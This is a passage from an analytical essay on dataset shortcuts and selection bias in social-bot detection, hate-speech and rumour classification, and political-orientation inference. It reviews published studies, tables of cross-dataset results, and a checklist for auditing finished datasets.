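Labelling can also create a shortcut. The researchers behind twibot-2020 started from well-known users and followed links from account to account. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) describes the crawl as designed to cover diverse subjects and types of bot. Hired workers then labelled the accounts, and the researchers dropped those on which the workers disagreed. But the researchers labelled every account with Twitter's verified badge as human without asking the workers. Classifying accounts by verified status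 alone gives an accuracy of 0.82, compared with 0.87 for the best published model.

### Simple trees on eleven bot datasets

Hays and colleagues repeated the exercise on eleven public datasets, using trees that ask at most four questions in a row. They gave each tree only the kinds of feature that the best published model for that dataset had used. They then trained a random forest, which averages many larger trees, on all the datasets but one, and tested it on the omitted dataset and on held-out accounts from the others. In the table, the best published accuracy is the tree's accuracy plus the gap Hays and colleagues report.

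| Dataset | Questions in a row | Accuracy of the simple tree | Best published accuracy | Forest's balanced accuracy on its own datasets | Forest's balanced accuracy on the dataset left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| caverlee-2011 | 2 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| yang-2013 | 4 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| cresci-2015 | 3 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| gilani-2017 | 3 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.52 |
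| cresci-2017 | 1 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| stock-2018 | 3 | 0.80 | – | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| midterm-2018 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| pan-2019 | 2 | 0.92 | 0.95 | – | – |
| rtbust-2019 | 4 | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| feedback-2019 | 3 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| twibot-2020 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.55 |

The simple tree comes within five points of the published score on seven of the ten datasets that have one. The widest gap, on rtbust-2019, may, like the narrow ones, result from how the data was collected. The dataset's creators picked out the bots by their suspicious retweet timing, and the best model there uses the time between an account's retweets. Hays and colleagues had no timing data to give their tree.

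The forest's balanced accuracy on the dataset left out was between 0.52 and 0.62 in seven of ten cases. Shared accounts explain two of the three exceptions. The datasets cresci-2015 and cresci-2017 include the same purchased fake followers, so leaving one out still leaves some of its accounts in the training data. Hays and colleagues suggest that similar collection methods explain the third, midterm-2018, which consists of accounts that used hashtags about the 2018 American elections. This explanation is weaker, because their descriptions of the datasets list no accounts that midterm-2018 shares with the others.

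They also trained a forest on each dataset separately and tested it on each of the others, using only four counts: followers, accounts followed, tweets, and lists that include the account. Most results were no better than guessing. Some were clearly below 0.5, which can happen when humans are the less active accounts in one dataset and the more active ones in another.

Developers often respond by combining many datasets in the hope of covering every kind of bot. To test this, Hays and colleagues took accounts of the same type and trained simple decision trees to predict which dataset each came from. A single yes-or-no question separated two sets of purchased fake followers with a balanced accuracy of 0.94. Balanced accuracy was 0.75 for spammers from seven datasets, where guessing would give 0.14, and 0.43 for humans from six datasets, where guessing would give 0.17. If each dataset covers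 a different small part of the range of accounts, combining them still leaves large gaps, and a new botnet may fall into one.

### A hate-speech classifier that reacts to football

Waseem and Hovy's tweets, already skewed by a few prolific authors, are also skewed by topic. Their search terms brought in many tweets about women as football commentators, and a large share of those were sexist. Wiegand and colleagues ranked words by pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often a word and a class occur together than expected by chance. In Waseem and Hovy's data, the ten words most strongly tied to abuse included "commentator", "football", "announcer", "sport" and "driver". In Founta and colleagues' 2018 dataset, built from a near-random sample of Twitter, the top ten were almost all swear words and slurs.

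Wiegand and colleagues then trained a classifier on Waseem and Hovy's tweets, where its macro-F1 in cross-validation was 0.805, and ran it on 500 random tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70 per cent of them as abusive, but when the researchers read the tweets, they found that at most 5 per cent were. The classifier's precision was therefore at most about 7 per cent (25 correct flags out of 350), its false-positive rate was at least 68 per cent, and its accuracy was at most 35 per cent.

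To measure how much of that score came from the topic, Wiegand and colleagues deleted 25 topic words unrelated to abuse and retrained the classifier. Macro-F1 fell from 0.805 to 0.747. When they instead deleted the 17 terms that Waseem and Hovy had searched for, it fell to 0.763. Among those search terms, "WomenAgainstFeminism" predicted abusive tweets and "gamergate" predicted harmless ones. These drops understate the effect of the topic, because Wiegand and colleagues looked for topic words only among the 100 most predictive words.

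They also merged all the categories of abuse into one, trained the same kind of classifier on each of six datasets, and tested it on the others. In the table, each row is a training set and each column a test set. The bold diagonal shows cross-validation within one dataset. The collectors of the first three datasets started from random samples and added likely abuse, or did something similar. The collectors of the last three chose their topics.

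| Trained on | Wikipedia comments | Founta | Razavi | Warner | Waseem and Hovy | Kumar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | **88.2** | 85.8 | 76.2 | 63.9 | 60.3 | 62.5 |
| Founta (Twitter) | 84.7 | **87.3** | 70.1 | 66.1 | 64.8 | 61.3 |
| Razavi (mixed sources) | 72.2 | 73.3 | **83.3** | 60.2 | 61.8 | 60.6 |
| Warner (mixed sources) | 54.8 | 55.7 | 49.3 | **71.8** | 61.8 | 52.9 |
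| Waseem and Hovy (Twitter) | 61.2 | 60.9 | 53.0 | 61.7 | **80.5** | 55.2 |
| Kumar (Facebook) | 69.3 | 65.9 | 63.0 | 55.7 | 59.2 | **70.4** |

A classifier trained on either the Wikipedia comments or Founta's tweets loses only two or three points when tested on the other, although they come from different websites. Founta's tweets and Waseem and Hovy's both come from Twitter, but the loss between them is 16 to 26 points. A change of platform therefore can't explain the failures. They happen partly because the datasets contain different kinds of abuse. About three quarters of the abusive posts in the Wikipedia and Founta datasets include an openly abusive word, compared with 44 per cent in Waseem and Hovy's, and insults without such words are harder for a classifier to learn.

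Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, tried to separate the effect of sampling from that of the text source by drawing random and topic-based samples from a single collection. With Wikipedia comments, F1 on the abusive class was 65.6 for random samples and 52.0 for topic-based ones. With comments from news sites, the figures were 33.7 and 28.9. The text source made the larger difference, so they concluded that it can matter more than the sampling strategy. But they trained and tested on the same kind of sample each time, so their figures show how hard each sample is but not whether a score on a topic-based sample carries over to general data.

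In one of their results, a narrower sample did give a higher score. When they kept only news-site comments that mentioned "Trump", F1 on the abusive class rose from 28.9 to 38.9. But abuse was also more common in those comments, at 13.6 per cent against 9.3, and higher prevalence raises F1 by itself. Recall also rose, from 18 to 27 per cent. The test set's class mix doesn't affect recall, but extra abusive examples in training can raise it.

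The harmless class can have a topic of its own, as the humans in cresci-2017 did. *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse* (Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko, 2020) sorted 160,000 Wikipedia comments into 20 topics with a program that groups texts by vocabulary, without labels. Eleven topics were about running Wikipedia, such as editing, sources and deletions. They made up 58 per cent of the harmless comments but 18 per cent of the toxic ones. A classifier trained on those topics alone labelled ordinary tweets toxic far more often than classifiers trained on the other topics.

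Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko then removed all eleven topics, 54 per cent of the dataset, and trained on the rest. Macro-F1 stayed at 0.89 on Wikipedia comments and rose from 0.89 to 0.90 on tweets. Removing only the harmless comments on those topics raised the tweet score to 0.91. The gain is small, but the deleted comments did not improve the score even on Wikipedia, and the developers could have found that out before paying anyone to label them. The classifier trained on the full dataset recognised 94 per cent of Founta's abusive tweets but only 26 per cent of Waseem and Hovy's sexist ones, a gap the overall scores don't show. Removing the topics barely helped with the sexist tweets.

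### Rumours about events the model has already seen

Rumour detection means deciding whether a post is a true rumour, a false one, an unverified one or not a rumour. To build a dataset, researchers usually take claims that fact-checkers have judged, search Twitter for each claim's keywords, and keep the most influential posts. In the datasets Twitter15 and Twitter16, every post about a claim gets that claim's label.

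*Probing Spurious Correlations in Popular Event-Based Rumor Detection Benchmarks* (Wu and Hooi, 2022) examines Twitter15's largest event, the death of the actor Paul Walker. All 80 posts about it have the label "true", and 78 contain his name. The paper's random split would put about 54 of these posts in the training data and 18 in the test data, some with identical wording. A model that associated "paul walker" with "true" would classify almost all 18 correctly, even if it had learned nothing else about rumours.

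Wu and Hooi tested eight published models on three datasets, first with posts from the same event allowed in both the training and test data, and then with each event's posts kept in only one of them. The four classes are about equally common, so random guessing would be right about 25 per cent of the time. As a baseline, they trained a random forest on two numbers, the count of comments and reposts a post received and the length of time these covered.

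| Dataset | Events | Accuracy of the eight models, events mixed | Accuracy of the eight models, events separated | Two-number baseline, events separated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter15 | 298 | 74.0–89.2% | 30.5–42.8% | 44.2% |
| Twitter16 | 182 | 72.7–90.2% | 28.8–44.3% | 55.6% |
| PHEME | 9 | 58.3–69.2% | 37.3–43.4% | 26.9% |

On Twitter15 and Twitter16, the two-number baseline beats all eight models, even though it doesn't use the text of the posts. Both datasets combine several older collections to balance the classes, and each collection has its own pattern. In Twitter16, for example, every post from one source is true, and those posts spread quickly and drew few replies. Separating the events did not remove these differences between sources. The PHEME posts come from a single source, and on them the baseline is close to chance.

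PHEME consists of conversations about nine breaking news events, and journalists labelled each rumour separately. Researchers commonly hold out one event at a time for testing. *Estimating predictive uncertainty for rumour verification models* (2020) says this imitates real use, where a model has to deal with rumours it has never seen. *Interpretable Rumor Detection in Microblogs by Attending to User Interactions* (2020) reports that one neural network had an F-score of 77.4 on a random split and 39.9 on a split by event.

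Lost keywords may not explain all of that 37.5-point fall. The mix of true, false and unverified rumours differs greatly from one PHEME event to another, so leaving out an event also changes the class mix. The events also differ greatly in size. The five largest contain 96 per cent of the posts in Wu and Hooi's sample, but a plain average over nine tests would give the smallest event as much weight as the largest.

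Wu and Hooi's own method adds information about a post's publisher, taken from that publisher's other posts. When the training and test sets covered different events, it raised accuracy over the best earlier model by 19 points on Twitter15 and 21 on Twitter16, but by only 3 on PHEME. They also found that most publishers in Twitter15 have posts with only one label. The gain may therefore come partly from recognising publishers, a shortcut that a split by user removes. A split by both event and publisher would show whether it does.

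Splitting by date is another option. *It's about Time* (2023) re-split four rumour datasets so that models trained on the earliest posts and were tested on the latest. This comes close to real use, but a long-running event can still appear in both the training and test data.

### Leaving out one botnet

Bots come in botnets, groups of accounts under a single operator. For *LOBO* ("leave one botnet out"), Echeverría, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2018) collected over 1.5 million bots from more than 20 sources. Their best classifier, trained on a mixture of these and about as many humans, was 97.8 per cent accurate. They then took 500 accounts from each of the larger botnets, removed one botnet from the training data, and tested the classifier on that botnet alone. They repeated this 100 times for each botnet.

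Average accuracy was 94.3 per cent with the botnet in the training data and 57.5 per cent without it. In three botnets, under 3 per cent of the accounts were detected. The two averages may not be directly comparable. The first is nearly the same for every botnet, so it probably covers the whole test set, including humans. The second is recall, since a botnet contains no humans.

A further experiment makes a cleaner comparison, because it changes only the number of accounts from the new botnet in the training data.

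| Botnet | 0 accounts | 4 accounts | 16 accounts | 256 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Bursty" bots that lured users to malicious sites | 97.4% | 97.7% | 98.1% | 99.8% |
| Bots caught by trap accounts | 80.0% | 79.7% | 80.0% | 84.3% |
| Bots that tweeted lines from Star Wars novels | 59.4% | 89.4% | 98.8% | 100% |
| Spammers of job offers | 4.0% | 51.9% | 95.2% | 99.5% |
| Spammers of links to scam sites | 1.7% | 4.3% | 25.7% | 81.6% |

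For the job-offer spammers, 16 examples raised recall from 4 to 95 per cent. A platform can adapt quickly to a new botnet of this kind, but someone has to find the first 16 accounts without the classifier's help.

The test leaves out bots but never humans. This is a serious gap because a classifier can pass by learning quirks of the human sample. The earthquake rule calls every account that never tweeted the word a bot, so it would detect a new botnet almost perfectly and pass. Echeverría and colleagues gathered their human accounts by starting from one real user and following links for up to four steps, so all of their humans came from one part of Twitter. A classifier that had learned the habits of users there would also pass.

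### Checks on a finished dataset

A developer can run most of these checks in an afternoon, with no new labels except in step 3:

1. Train a tree with one question, then trees with up to four, on the same features as the full model. Compare the balanced accuracies.
2. List the 100 words, or other features, most strongly tied to each class, including the harmless one. Mark those that have no bearing on the label, delete them, and retrain.
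3. For the worst of the marked words, collect a few hundred random posts that contain it and count how many the classifier flags. Read enough of them to estimate how many deserve it.
4. Within one class, train a model to guess which source or event each item came from. Success means that the sources differ in ways unrelated to the label.
5. Leave out one event, source or botnet at a time. Before training, remove anything that the held-out group shares with the others, such as duplicate posts or accounts. Report the score for each group as well as the average.

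When a one-question rule scores high, the dataset can't show whether the full model uses the same shortcut, so the full model's score is weak evidence that it will perform well on general data. A low score for the rule doesn't rule out a shortcut, because the shortcut may be spread over many weak features.

The fifth step fails when a whole class comes from one source. If all the human accounts in cresci-2017 come from the earthquake project, holding them out leaves no human accounts to train on, and holding out only some of them leaves the word in both the training and test sets. The developer then needs human accounts from another source. Wiegand and colleagues recommend testing on a different dataset for the same reason. For a single biased word, they suggest adding random posts that contain it. Random tweets about football are rarely sexist, so adding them would weaken the false link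 between football and sexism.

### The reply from Cresci and colleagues

Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues (2023), who had built several of the datasets in question, objected to the analysis by Hays and colleagues soon after its release. In *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research*, they mainly argue that the simple trees exploit leaked information about how researchers collected the accounts, which nobody has when looking for unknown bots. They consider it unfair to compare such trees with serious detectors, since each tree is fitted to the quirks of one dataset and would be useless elsewhere.

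Hays and colleagues agree that the trees are useless as detectors, but the charge of leakage is harder to support. Cresci and colleagues write that the tree was given only the collection keyword. According to Hays and colleagues, the tree selected the word from all the words in the tweets, and they learned its origin only later, when they looked up some of the accounts. The word also appears in the account's own tweets, so any detector that reads tweets has it at prediction time. The earthquake rule does count as leakage under Kapoor and Narayanan's wide definition, but in that case the leak is in the dataset, and every model trained on that dataset can use it.

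The complaint about fairness is partly right. A complex model may match the accuracy of a one-question decision tree on cresci-2017 while relying on better signals. Some detectors also learn without labels, so they cannot pick up the link between a word and a label in training. But only a test on other data can show whether such models are better than the tree.

Cresci and colleagues also argue that bots in a dataset really are alike, through no fault of the dataset's creators. One operator creates and runs a botnet for one purpose, so its accounts share habits. The *LOBO* experiment supports this argument, since a botnet's accounts must be very similar if a classifier can recognise it after 16 examples. This similarity explains why a detector misses new botnets, but it does not explain the earthquake rule or the verified-account rule, because both rely on a trait of the human accounts.

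Nobody can draw a random sample of all bots, because operators hide and the number of undiscovered botnets is unknown. A developer can draw a random sample of accounts, but the people labelling them will miss the best disguised bots. So however carefully researchers collect a bot dataset, a classifier's accuracy on it cannot support a claim about bots in general. The same is true of the near-perfect accuracy figures on existing datasets.

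The two groups disagree less about the facts than their exchange suggests. Cresci and colleagues concede that the datasets are somewhat biased and that detectors trained on labelled examples generalise poorly, and they note that they and others had published this before. They add that detectors have led platforms to remove real malicious accounts, which is a fair defence of using a detector on the kind of bot it was built for.

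### Bot detection across datasets in 2026

Most of the evidence for new detectors still comes from the familiar datasets. *CSC* (2026), a detector published in September, relies mainly on TwiBot-22 and on TwiBot-20, the dataset with the verified-account shortcut. It uses a set of Reddit bots driven by language models only as a side check, because the data don't fit the format of the Twitter sets. Researchers can find the problem even within a single dataset if they divide it by community. *Boosting Bot Detection via Heterophily-Aware Representation Learning and Prototype-Guided Cluster Discovery* (2025) split one dataset into ten groups of closely connected accounts and found that detectors trained on labelled accounts and their connections generalised poorly from one group to another.

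The most direct attempt to solve the problem is *Generalizable Social Bot Detection via Multi-Granularity Summarization and Domain-Invariant Learning* (Qiao, Tang and colleagues, 2026). They trained a detector on 13 older datasets and tested it on two later, held-out ones: TwiBot-2020 and Fox-2023, a set of bots that post with the help of language models. Their method uses a language model to summarise each account's posts and turn its profile into text, so that every dataset has the same form. During training, a second network is trained to predict which dataset each account came from, while the detector is trained to make that prediction fail.

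| Detector | Macro-F1 on TwiBot-2020 | Macro-F1 on Fox-2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Four traditional methods, profile data only | 47.7–68.5 | 23.4–35.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, prompted without training | 38.5 | 56.9 |
| GPT-5.4-nano, prompted without training | 47.1 | 39.4 |
| Qiao and colleagues' method | 76.7 | 94.1 |

The new method transfers much better than the random forests of 2023. The anti-guessing step and a related one, which draws accounts of the same class together across datasets, add only about 2 points on TwiBot-2020 and 5 on Fox-2023, so most of the improvement comes from something else, probably the uniform text and the fine-tuned language model. The prompted models are not the strongest available in 2026, so their scores are weak evidence of what prompting alone could achieve.

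Hays and colleagues' rule, which checks only whether an account is verified, scores slightly higher on TwiBot-2020 than Qiao and colleagues' detector. The rule has an accuracy of 0.82, and Hays and colleagues' other figures imply a macro-F1 of about 0.8. The detector has an accuracy of 0.798 and a macro-F1 of 0.767. The comparison favours the rule, because Hays and colleagues fitted it to TwiBot-2020. But the detector's 13 training datasets include one of verified accounts and one of celebrities, so it may have learned the same shortcut. Testing it only on unverified accounts, where the rule is useless, would show how much it has learned beyond that shortcut.

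Results were worse in a test where the researchers ran the bots themselves and so knew the labels were correct. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) used a small social network built for experiments, with 225 recruited people and 80 bots. Two detectors, each trained in turn on TwiBot-20, Cresci-2017 and Caverlee-2011, had accuracies between 0.385 and 0.558. One of the six combinations labeled every account a bot and had a precision of 0.513, so about half of the accounts in the comparison were bots and random guessing would have had an accuracy of about 0.5.

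The bots had learned to evade a detector through trial and error, so these scores probably understate performance on ordinary bots. When La Gatta and colleagues retrained one detector on accounts from the experiment itself, its F1 score in cross-validation rose from 0.559 to 0.723. About half the accounts were bots, so labeling every account a bot would score 0.68.

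## When only clear-cut cases are kept

A sample of posts from many users about many events can still be narrow if the developer keeps only the cases that are easy to classify. Some researchers look for people who declare their class, such as users who call themselves conservative in their profile. Others pick people whose public role makes their class clear, such as members of Congress. Still others pay several people to label each item and discard the items on which the labelers disagree, as twibot-2020 did with accounts. All of these methods give reliable labels cheaply. But cases that are easy for people to label are usually easy for a classifier too, and the sample loses harder cases such as voters with mild views, posts that are offensive without being hateful, and patients with early disease.

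An invented example shows how much a filter on agreement can add to a score. Half the posts in a collection are clear and half are borderline, and three people label each post as abusive or harmless. Each of them picks the more popular answer with probability $q$, which is 0.95 for a clear post and 0.6 for a borderline one. If the developer keeps only the posts on which all three agree, a post survives with probability

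$$q^3 + (1-q)^3$$

which is 0.86 for a clear post and 0.28 for a borderline one. Clear posts now make up 75 per cent of the dataset instead of 50. A classifier that is right on 95 per cent of clear posts and 60 per cent of borderline ones has an accuracy of 0.775 on the full collection and 0.86 on the filtered dataset. It uses no shortcut, and its accuracy on each kind of post stays the same. Splitting the data by user or by event would not expose the problem, because the borderline posts are missing from both the training and the test data.

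### Politicians, partisans and ordinary users

By 2012, several research groups had reported that they could tell whether a Twitter user was a Republican or a Democrat with an accuracy above 90 per cent. Cohen and Ruths (2013), in *Classifying Political Orientation on Twitter*, pointed out that the users in those studies were politicians, people listed in directories of party supporters, or people who stated their politics in their profiles. Ruths had co-written one of the studies. To find out what this selection did to the accuracy, they built three groups of American users and downloaded each user's latest 1,000 tweets:

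- **Politicians:** 397 state governors, senators and members of the House of Representatives, whose parties appear on official websites.
- **Declared partisans:** 1,837 users whose profiles named a party or contained the word "liberal" or "conservative". The researchers read the profiles and removed users who mentioned a party only to attack it.
- **Ordinary users:** 262 users whose profiles mentioned no party and no partisan hashtag, but who sometimes tweeted about politics.

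To build the third group, Cohen and Ruths started with 10,000 users. Reading 1,000 tweets from each was impractical, so they picked up to ten political tweets per user and paid online workers to label the user as Republican, Democrat or unknown. Five workers judged each user, and the user stayed in the dataset only if at least three agreed on a party.

To find political tweets, they searched only for neutral hashtags that politicians used. They counted each party's uses of every hashtag that the politicians had used more than 50 times. If one party had used a hashtag at least 75 times more than the other, they called it discriminative, and otherwise neutral. Searching for discriminative hashtags would have inflated the classifier's accuracy, because every user found that way would have tweeted at least one tag that one party favours. The workers would probably have relied on that tag to label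 the user, and the classifier would have found the same tag in the user's tweets.

The rule counts some partisan hashtags as neutral. A hashtag that Republicans used 60 times and Democrats never used counts as neutral because the difference is below 75. Partisan hashtags also appeared elsewhere in the ordinary users' tweets. The conservative hashtag #tcot, which ranked second among politicians, ranked 26th among ordinary users and only 312th among declared partisans. If these partisan hashtags had any effect, they made the ordinary users easier to classify.

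Cohen and Ruths trained and tested a standard classifier within each group by tenfold cross-validation. Its features were mainly the words, hashtags and mentions that best separated the two parties.

| | Politicians | Declared partisans | Ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans / Democrats | 203 / 194 | 860 / 977 | 105 / 157 |
| Accuracy of the classifier | 91% | 84% | 68% |
| Accuracy of always guessing the larger party | 51% | 53% | 60% |
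| Share of the guessing rule's errors that the classifier removes | 82% | 66% | 20% |
| Tweets that use the most one-sided quarter of hashtags | 44% | 32% | 24% |
| Overlap between the two parties' topics | 37% | 48% | 61% |

The third and fourth rows are calculated from the first two. The fall is steeper than it looks, since the classifier's lead over guessing shrinks from 40 points to 8. Cohen and Ruths do not say whether they balanced the classes before testing. If they did, guessing would be right half the time, and the classifier would make 36 per cent fewer errors than guessing on ordinary users. With only 262 users in the group, the 95 per cent interval around 68 per cent runs from about 62 to 74.

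The last two rows help explain the drop. Among ordinary users, the most one-sided quarter of hashtags appeared in about a quarter of the tweets, as would happen if users chose hashtags without regard to party. Republicans and Democrats in this group also wrote about largely the same topics, so the classifier had little to separate them by. Only 9 per cent of the most discriminative features were common to politicians and ordinary users, so the words and tags that worked best for politicians were of almost no use for ordinary users.

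The text and tables of the paper disagree in places. The abstract gives the accuracy on ordinary users as 65 per cent, and the table gives 68. The text puts 327 people in that group, and the table 262. A bigger problem is the claim that a classifier trained on politicians was right about only 11 per cent of ordinary users. A two-class classifier that did so badly would be a very good one, because reversing all its answers would make it right 89 per cent of the time. The paper's own cross-group table has no value below 54 per cent:

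| | Politicians | Declared partisans | Ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Politicians** | 91% | 72% | 66% |
| **Declared partisans** | 62% | 84% | 69% |
| **Ordinary users** | 54% | 57% | 68% |

Cohen and Ruths do not state whether the rows or the columns are the training groups, and the interpretation of their results depends on which they are. If the rows are, a classifier trained on declared partisans correctly classifies 69 per cent of ordinary users, as many as one trained on ordinary users, so ordinary users are simply hard to classify. If the columns are, the same classifier correctly classifies 57 per cent of them, which is worse than guessing, so training on clear-cut users lowers accuracy further. Either way, the evidence does not support Cohen and Ruths's statement that the transferred classifiers did worse than chance.

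Even the "ordinary" group had been through a filter. Of the 10,000 users, only 1,500 reached the workers, and about 3 per cent of the 10,000 ended up with a label. The figure of 68 per cent gives no information about the other 97 per cent. If a share $c$ of users could be labelled and the classifier's accuracy on them is $a$, its accuracy $A$ on all users lies in the range

$$c\,a \;\le\; A \;\le\; c\,a + (1-c)$$

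With $c = 0.026$ and $a = 0.68$, that range runs from 0.02 to 0.99. Many of the unlabelled users may also support neither party, and a classifier that can output only "Republican" or "Democrat" misclassifies all of them.

### Survey answers as labels

The workers' labels may be wrong, because they came from strangers reading ten tweets. If one label in ten was wrong, independently of the classifier's errors, a measured accuracy of 68 per cent would correspond to a true accuracy of about 72 per cent. Preoţiuc-Pietro, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Binary Labels*, avoided this problem by paying 3,938 American Twitter users to share their account names and fill in a survey, in which they rated their own politics on a seven-point scale from "very conservative" (1) to "very liberal" (7). The researchers then downloaded up to 3,200 tweets from each user.

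For comparison, the researchers collected 13,651 users by the older method, which counted a user as liberal if they followed four named liberal politicians and none of four named conservatives, and as conservative if they did the opposite. They then trained classifiers to separate opposing groups, once using 500 clusters of related words and once using a list of political terms. The first three score columns show AUROC.

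| Groups compared | Word clusters | Political terms | Political terms, trained on followers of politicians | Political words as a share of all words (conservative / liberal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followers of politicians | 0.891 | 0.972 | – | 2.64% / 2.95% |
| Very conservative and very liberal | 0.785 | 0.785 | 0.766 | 0.76% / 0.76% |
| Conservative and liberal | 0.662 | 0.679 | 0.677 | 0.55% / 0.51% |
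| Moderately conservative and moderately liberal | 0.581 | 0.590 | 0.625 | 0.42% / 0.46% |

Even people who called themselves very liberal or very conservative used political words less than a third as often as followers of politicians did. The classifier ranked a random moderate conservative and a random moderate liberal in the right order only 58 or 59% of the time.

A classifier's score can depend heavily on the people in the test. Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues trained a classifier on moderates, using political terms. Its AUROC was 0.590 on other moderates and 0.891 on the followers of politicians. It had learned enough about partisan language to classify people who use a lot of it, but most people don't, so a better classifier of the same kind would have little more evidence to use.

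All of these tests leave out the exact middle of the scale. When the classifier had to choose among all seven positions, the best version was right 27.6 per cent of the time, against 19.6 per cent for always choosing the most common position. Most of its errors were off by only one point, so its guesses were closer than the accuracy figure suggests. The survey sample doesn't represent the general public either. Its members had signed up for paid surveys, about two thirds were women, and the researchers dropped 399 people who answered "apathetic" or "other". Those 399 are 10 per cent of the sample, a much smaller gap in coverage than 97 per cent.

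### One method, two kinds of user

Published accuracies often differ because the methods were tested on different groups of users. In *Party Prediction for Twitter*, Pelrine, Imouza and colleagues (2023) reviewed methods for guessing a user's party and graded each test by how hard its users were to classify. They then reran several methods on one set of users whose profiles contained words such as "gop" or "progressive", after dropping 70 people whose party the labellers could not determine. Some methods scored far higher on this set than in their original papers.

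| Method | Score on clear-cut users | Score on a wider group |
|---|---|---|
| Barberá's, based on whom a user follows | 96.4% (party words in the profile) | 78% (users matched to voter registration records) |
| POLITICS, a language model trained on political news | 97.8% (party words in the profile, two classes) | under 50% (three classes: left, right and centre) |
| Political Bias Inference API | 92% (US senators), 85% (users who state their politics) | 79% (randomly chosen users in one study) |

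These figures are only loosely comparable. Barberá's two come from different years, and Pelrine and colleagues tested only users who followed at least one politician and had used Twitter in every way that the competing methods required. POLITICS had an extra class to choose from, which lowers the chance level from 50 to 33 per cent. The last row comes from *I Won the Election!* (2021), a study of Twitter's warning labels that checked the tool against 200 users looked up by hand. The tool's accuracy was 82 per cent on the 100 users with the most tweets involving warning labels and 79 per cent on 100 chosen at random from the rest. All 200 were in the dataset because of such tweets, so even the random half were probably more political than most people.

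The same pattern appears outside the United States. *Does Twitter know your political views?* (2022) classified Polish users by party, based on which politicians' posts they liked. The F1 score was 0.85 for users who liked one party's posts far more than any other's. It was much lower for users who were difficult to classify, though still above 0.5.

Later papers can also misreport high figures when they copy them. The review by Pelrine and colleagues lists an accuracy of 97 per cent on 13,651 users for the method of Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues. That figure is an AUROC of 0.972, not an accuracy, and it was measured on followers of politicians rather than on the users whom the 2017 paper was about.

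To see how misclassification affects measured polarisation, Pelrine and colleagues randomly swapped a share of the party labels in a network of users who retweeted one another. At the lowest published accuracy, measured polarisation was about half what it was at the highest. A researcher who assumes 95 per cent accuracy for a group on which the method is right 70 per cent of the time would therefore greatly underestimate polarisation.

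Texts can also be selected for clarity. Yan, Lavoie and Das, in *The Perils of Classifying Political Orientation From Text*, needed articles with a known political leaning. Political articles in ordinary newspapers are mostly non-partisan, so they used speeches in Congress, two openly partisan news sites, and two openly partisan wikis. The AUROC was between 0.83 and 0.92 when they trained and tested a classifier on the same pair of sources, but between 0.49 and 0.67 when they tested it on a different pair. They also used the three classifiers to rank 500 Wikipedia administrators from liberal to conservative, and the three rankings had almost no correlation. The source shortcuts described in the last section explain part of the failure, because each label in the news and wiki data came from a single website.

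### Language models and ordinary users

Large language models can classify a user's politics without training on labelled users, so a narrow training set matters less for them, but a narrow test set matters as much as before. Törnberg (2024), in *Large Language Models Outperform Expert Coders and Supervised Classifiers*, found that GPT-4 could identify an American politician's party from a single tweet with 93.4 per cent accuracy, better than the experts and trained classifiers he compared it with. All of those tweets came from politicians, who were also the easiest group to classify in 2013.

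Later studies with other kinds of users report lower scores. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o the arguments of 3,511 self-declared Republicans and Democrats from among the 42,906 debaters on Debate.org. Macro-F1 per user was 0.750 on debates about politics and 0.685 on other subjects, compared with 0.5 for guessing. They also tested about 2,000 Reddit users from two partisan forums, r/Conservative and r/democrats, and got 0.799 from comments on non-political subjects.

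The Reddit score is high partly because Lee and colleagues kept only people whose comments the partisan forum had, on average, voted up. Someone who belongs to r/Conservative and gets upvoted there has clearer politics than most voters, whatever else they write about. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their users are more willing than average to signal their politics and that the results may not carry over to the wider population.

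Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025), in *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, used a sample closer to ordinary users. They had the account names and survey answers of 1,384 people, most of them outside the United States, and asked GPT-4o and o3 to look up each account and guess the person's age, sex, social class and politics. The guesses about politics were the least accurate, and o3 was right no more than half the time when choosing among three political classes. GPT-4o did better, but it was significantly less accurate on conservatives.

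For this test, Alizadeh and colleagues merged "somewhat liberal", "moderate" and "somewhat conservative" into one "moderate" class. This is better than dropping the mild partisans, but the model no longer has to tell a mild liberal from a mild conservative, the distinction the 2017 classifiers were weakest at making. Merging also makes the moderate class large, so a model that always answered "moderate" could score well above 33 per cent.

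Another way to keep unclear cases is to add an "unsure" class. Singh, Mondal and Menczer (2026), in *F\*\*\* You Biden*, used GPT-4o-mini to sort posts about the 2024 American election into Democratic, Republican and unsure, and had two people label 384 posts as a check. F1 was 0.80 for Democratic posts, 0.81 for Republican ones and 0.59 for unsure ones. The model assigned a party to 43 per cent of the posts that the human labellers called unsure. Dropping the unclear posts would have removed those errors and raised the macro-F1 from 0.73 to at least 0.81. Even with the unclear posts included, this is a filtered set, because the researchers found the posts by searching for political keywords.

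Ordinary users were still harder to classify than politicians in the work of 2025 and 2026, but the evidence has gaps. These studies differ in their users, classes and measures, so the differences between their scores don't show how much performance drops when a classifier moves from politicians to the public. The models are also well behind the best ones available by late 2026, and newer models may pick up weaker signals. *Stay Tuned* (Griswold, Robbins and Pollard, 2025) used a better design, testing the same models on tweets about Joe Biden and Donald Trump from members of Congress and from general users, with one tweet per general user. Even there, the list of general users was skewed towards people who tweet a lot.

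### Spectrum bias in medicine

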